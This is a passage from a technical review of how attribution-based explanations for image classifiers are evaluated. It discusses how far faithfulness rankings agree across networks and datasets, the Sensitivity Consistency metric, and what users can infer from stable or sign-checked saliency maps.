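### Whether faithfulness tests can fill the gap

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, checked whether the ranking of explainers by faithfulness holds across settings, which would let researchers identify the most faithful one once for everyone to use. They compared eight explainers on six networks and four datasets (ImageNet, food photographs, satellite images and scenes). They removed pixels either from most to least important or in the opposite order, and ranked the explainers by the effect on the classifier.

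They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8:

| What differed | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is strict for a ranking of eight explainers. Swapping only the first and fourth lowers the correlation to 0.79. But some of the observed differences were much larger. On ImageNet, layer-wise relevance propagation came last on Inception-v4 but did far better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. On VGG-19, Guided Backprop did very well with ImageNet but came third from last with food photographs.

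ROAD, a newer method of filling in removed pixels, didn't produce strong correlations in the four settings where Duan and colleagues tried it. But rankings stayed nearly the same at different points in a single network's training. It is therefore reasonable to choose an explainer late in training and keep it for the finished network, but not to use that choice for another network.

When Duan and colleagues combined all their results into one ranking, gradient times input came first and Integrated Gradients second. Binder and colleagues found nearly the reverse on ImageNet, where Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat both. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blurred content, while Duan and colleagues removed individual pixels, which may partly explain the difference. Duan and colleagues suggest that gradient times input did well because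 its attributions are more stable, but their experiment measured the effect of removing pixels, not stability.

#### Sensitivity Consistency

Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposed in 2025 that a map should change when the prediction changes and stay the same when it doesn't. The method divides an image into patches and hides random selections of them thousands of times. For each altered image $x_i$, it records the change in the classifier's confidence, $\Delta P_i$, and the rank correlation $\rho$ between the new map and the original. Each patch $k$ then gets two scores:

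$$S_k^{\text{prediction}} = \sum_i (1 - \Delta P_i)\,M_{ik} \qquad S_k^{\text{map}} = \sum_i \rho\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_i)\big)\,M_{ik}$$

Here $M_{ik}$ is 1 if patch $k$ is visible in altered image $i$ and 0 if it is hidden. Sensitivity Consistency is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is high if the patches that preserve the prediction also preserve the map.

This improves on stability alone, because it doesn't reward a map for never changing. However, the scores depend heavily on the dataset. Layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 on MNIST to −0.012 on CIFAR-10, where DeepLIFT led with 0.351. In a small ImageNet test with a vision transformer and ten classes, DeepLIFT did poorly, and Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did best. The 21 people who rated the ImageNet maps also liked those two, but their ratings don't establish that the maps are faithful.

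Sensitivity Consistency can't check whether attributions have the correct sign. If an explainer reversed the sign of every attribution, the rank correlation between any two of its maps would stay the same, and so would the explainer's score. The measure tests whether a map changes when it should, not whether the map supports the right conclusion about any patch.

### What a user may infer

If a map is unstable, the user shouldn't rely on its fine details or assume they apply to similar photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues cautioned that instability doesn't prove the explainer made an error. Running the explainer again on the same photograph shows whether random sampling is the cause. If it isn't, averaging the map over larger regions may still reveal a stable pattern.

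If a map is stable, the user can infer that it doesn't depend on the particular noise, seed or alteration tested. The map could still be an edge drawing, a fixed pattern or the product of an unsuitable baseline. Before interpreting it, the user should at least recompute it with random weights and with another reasonable baseline.

A stable map whose signs match measured effects is much better evidence. To check the signs, the user can replace one region at a time with the explainer's baseline and see whether the score falls when the region's attributions sum to a positive number and rises when they sum to a negative one. If positive and negative signs are equally common, at least nine of ten regions would match by chance only about 1% of the time. If 80% of both the regions' summed attributions and the measured effects are positive, the chance is 12%, so the test should include enough regions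 with negative sums.

After such a test, the user can reasonably believe that these regions count for or against the class in this classifier, compared with this baseline. Stability then suggests that the same holds for slightly altered copies of the photograph. However, brightening a region with a positive attribution might not raise the score. The user would also have to measure the effects again after the classifier is retrained.
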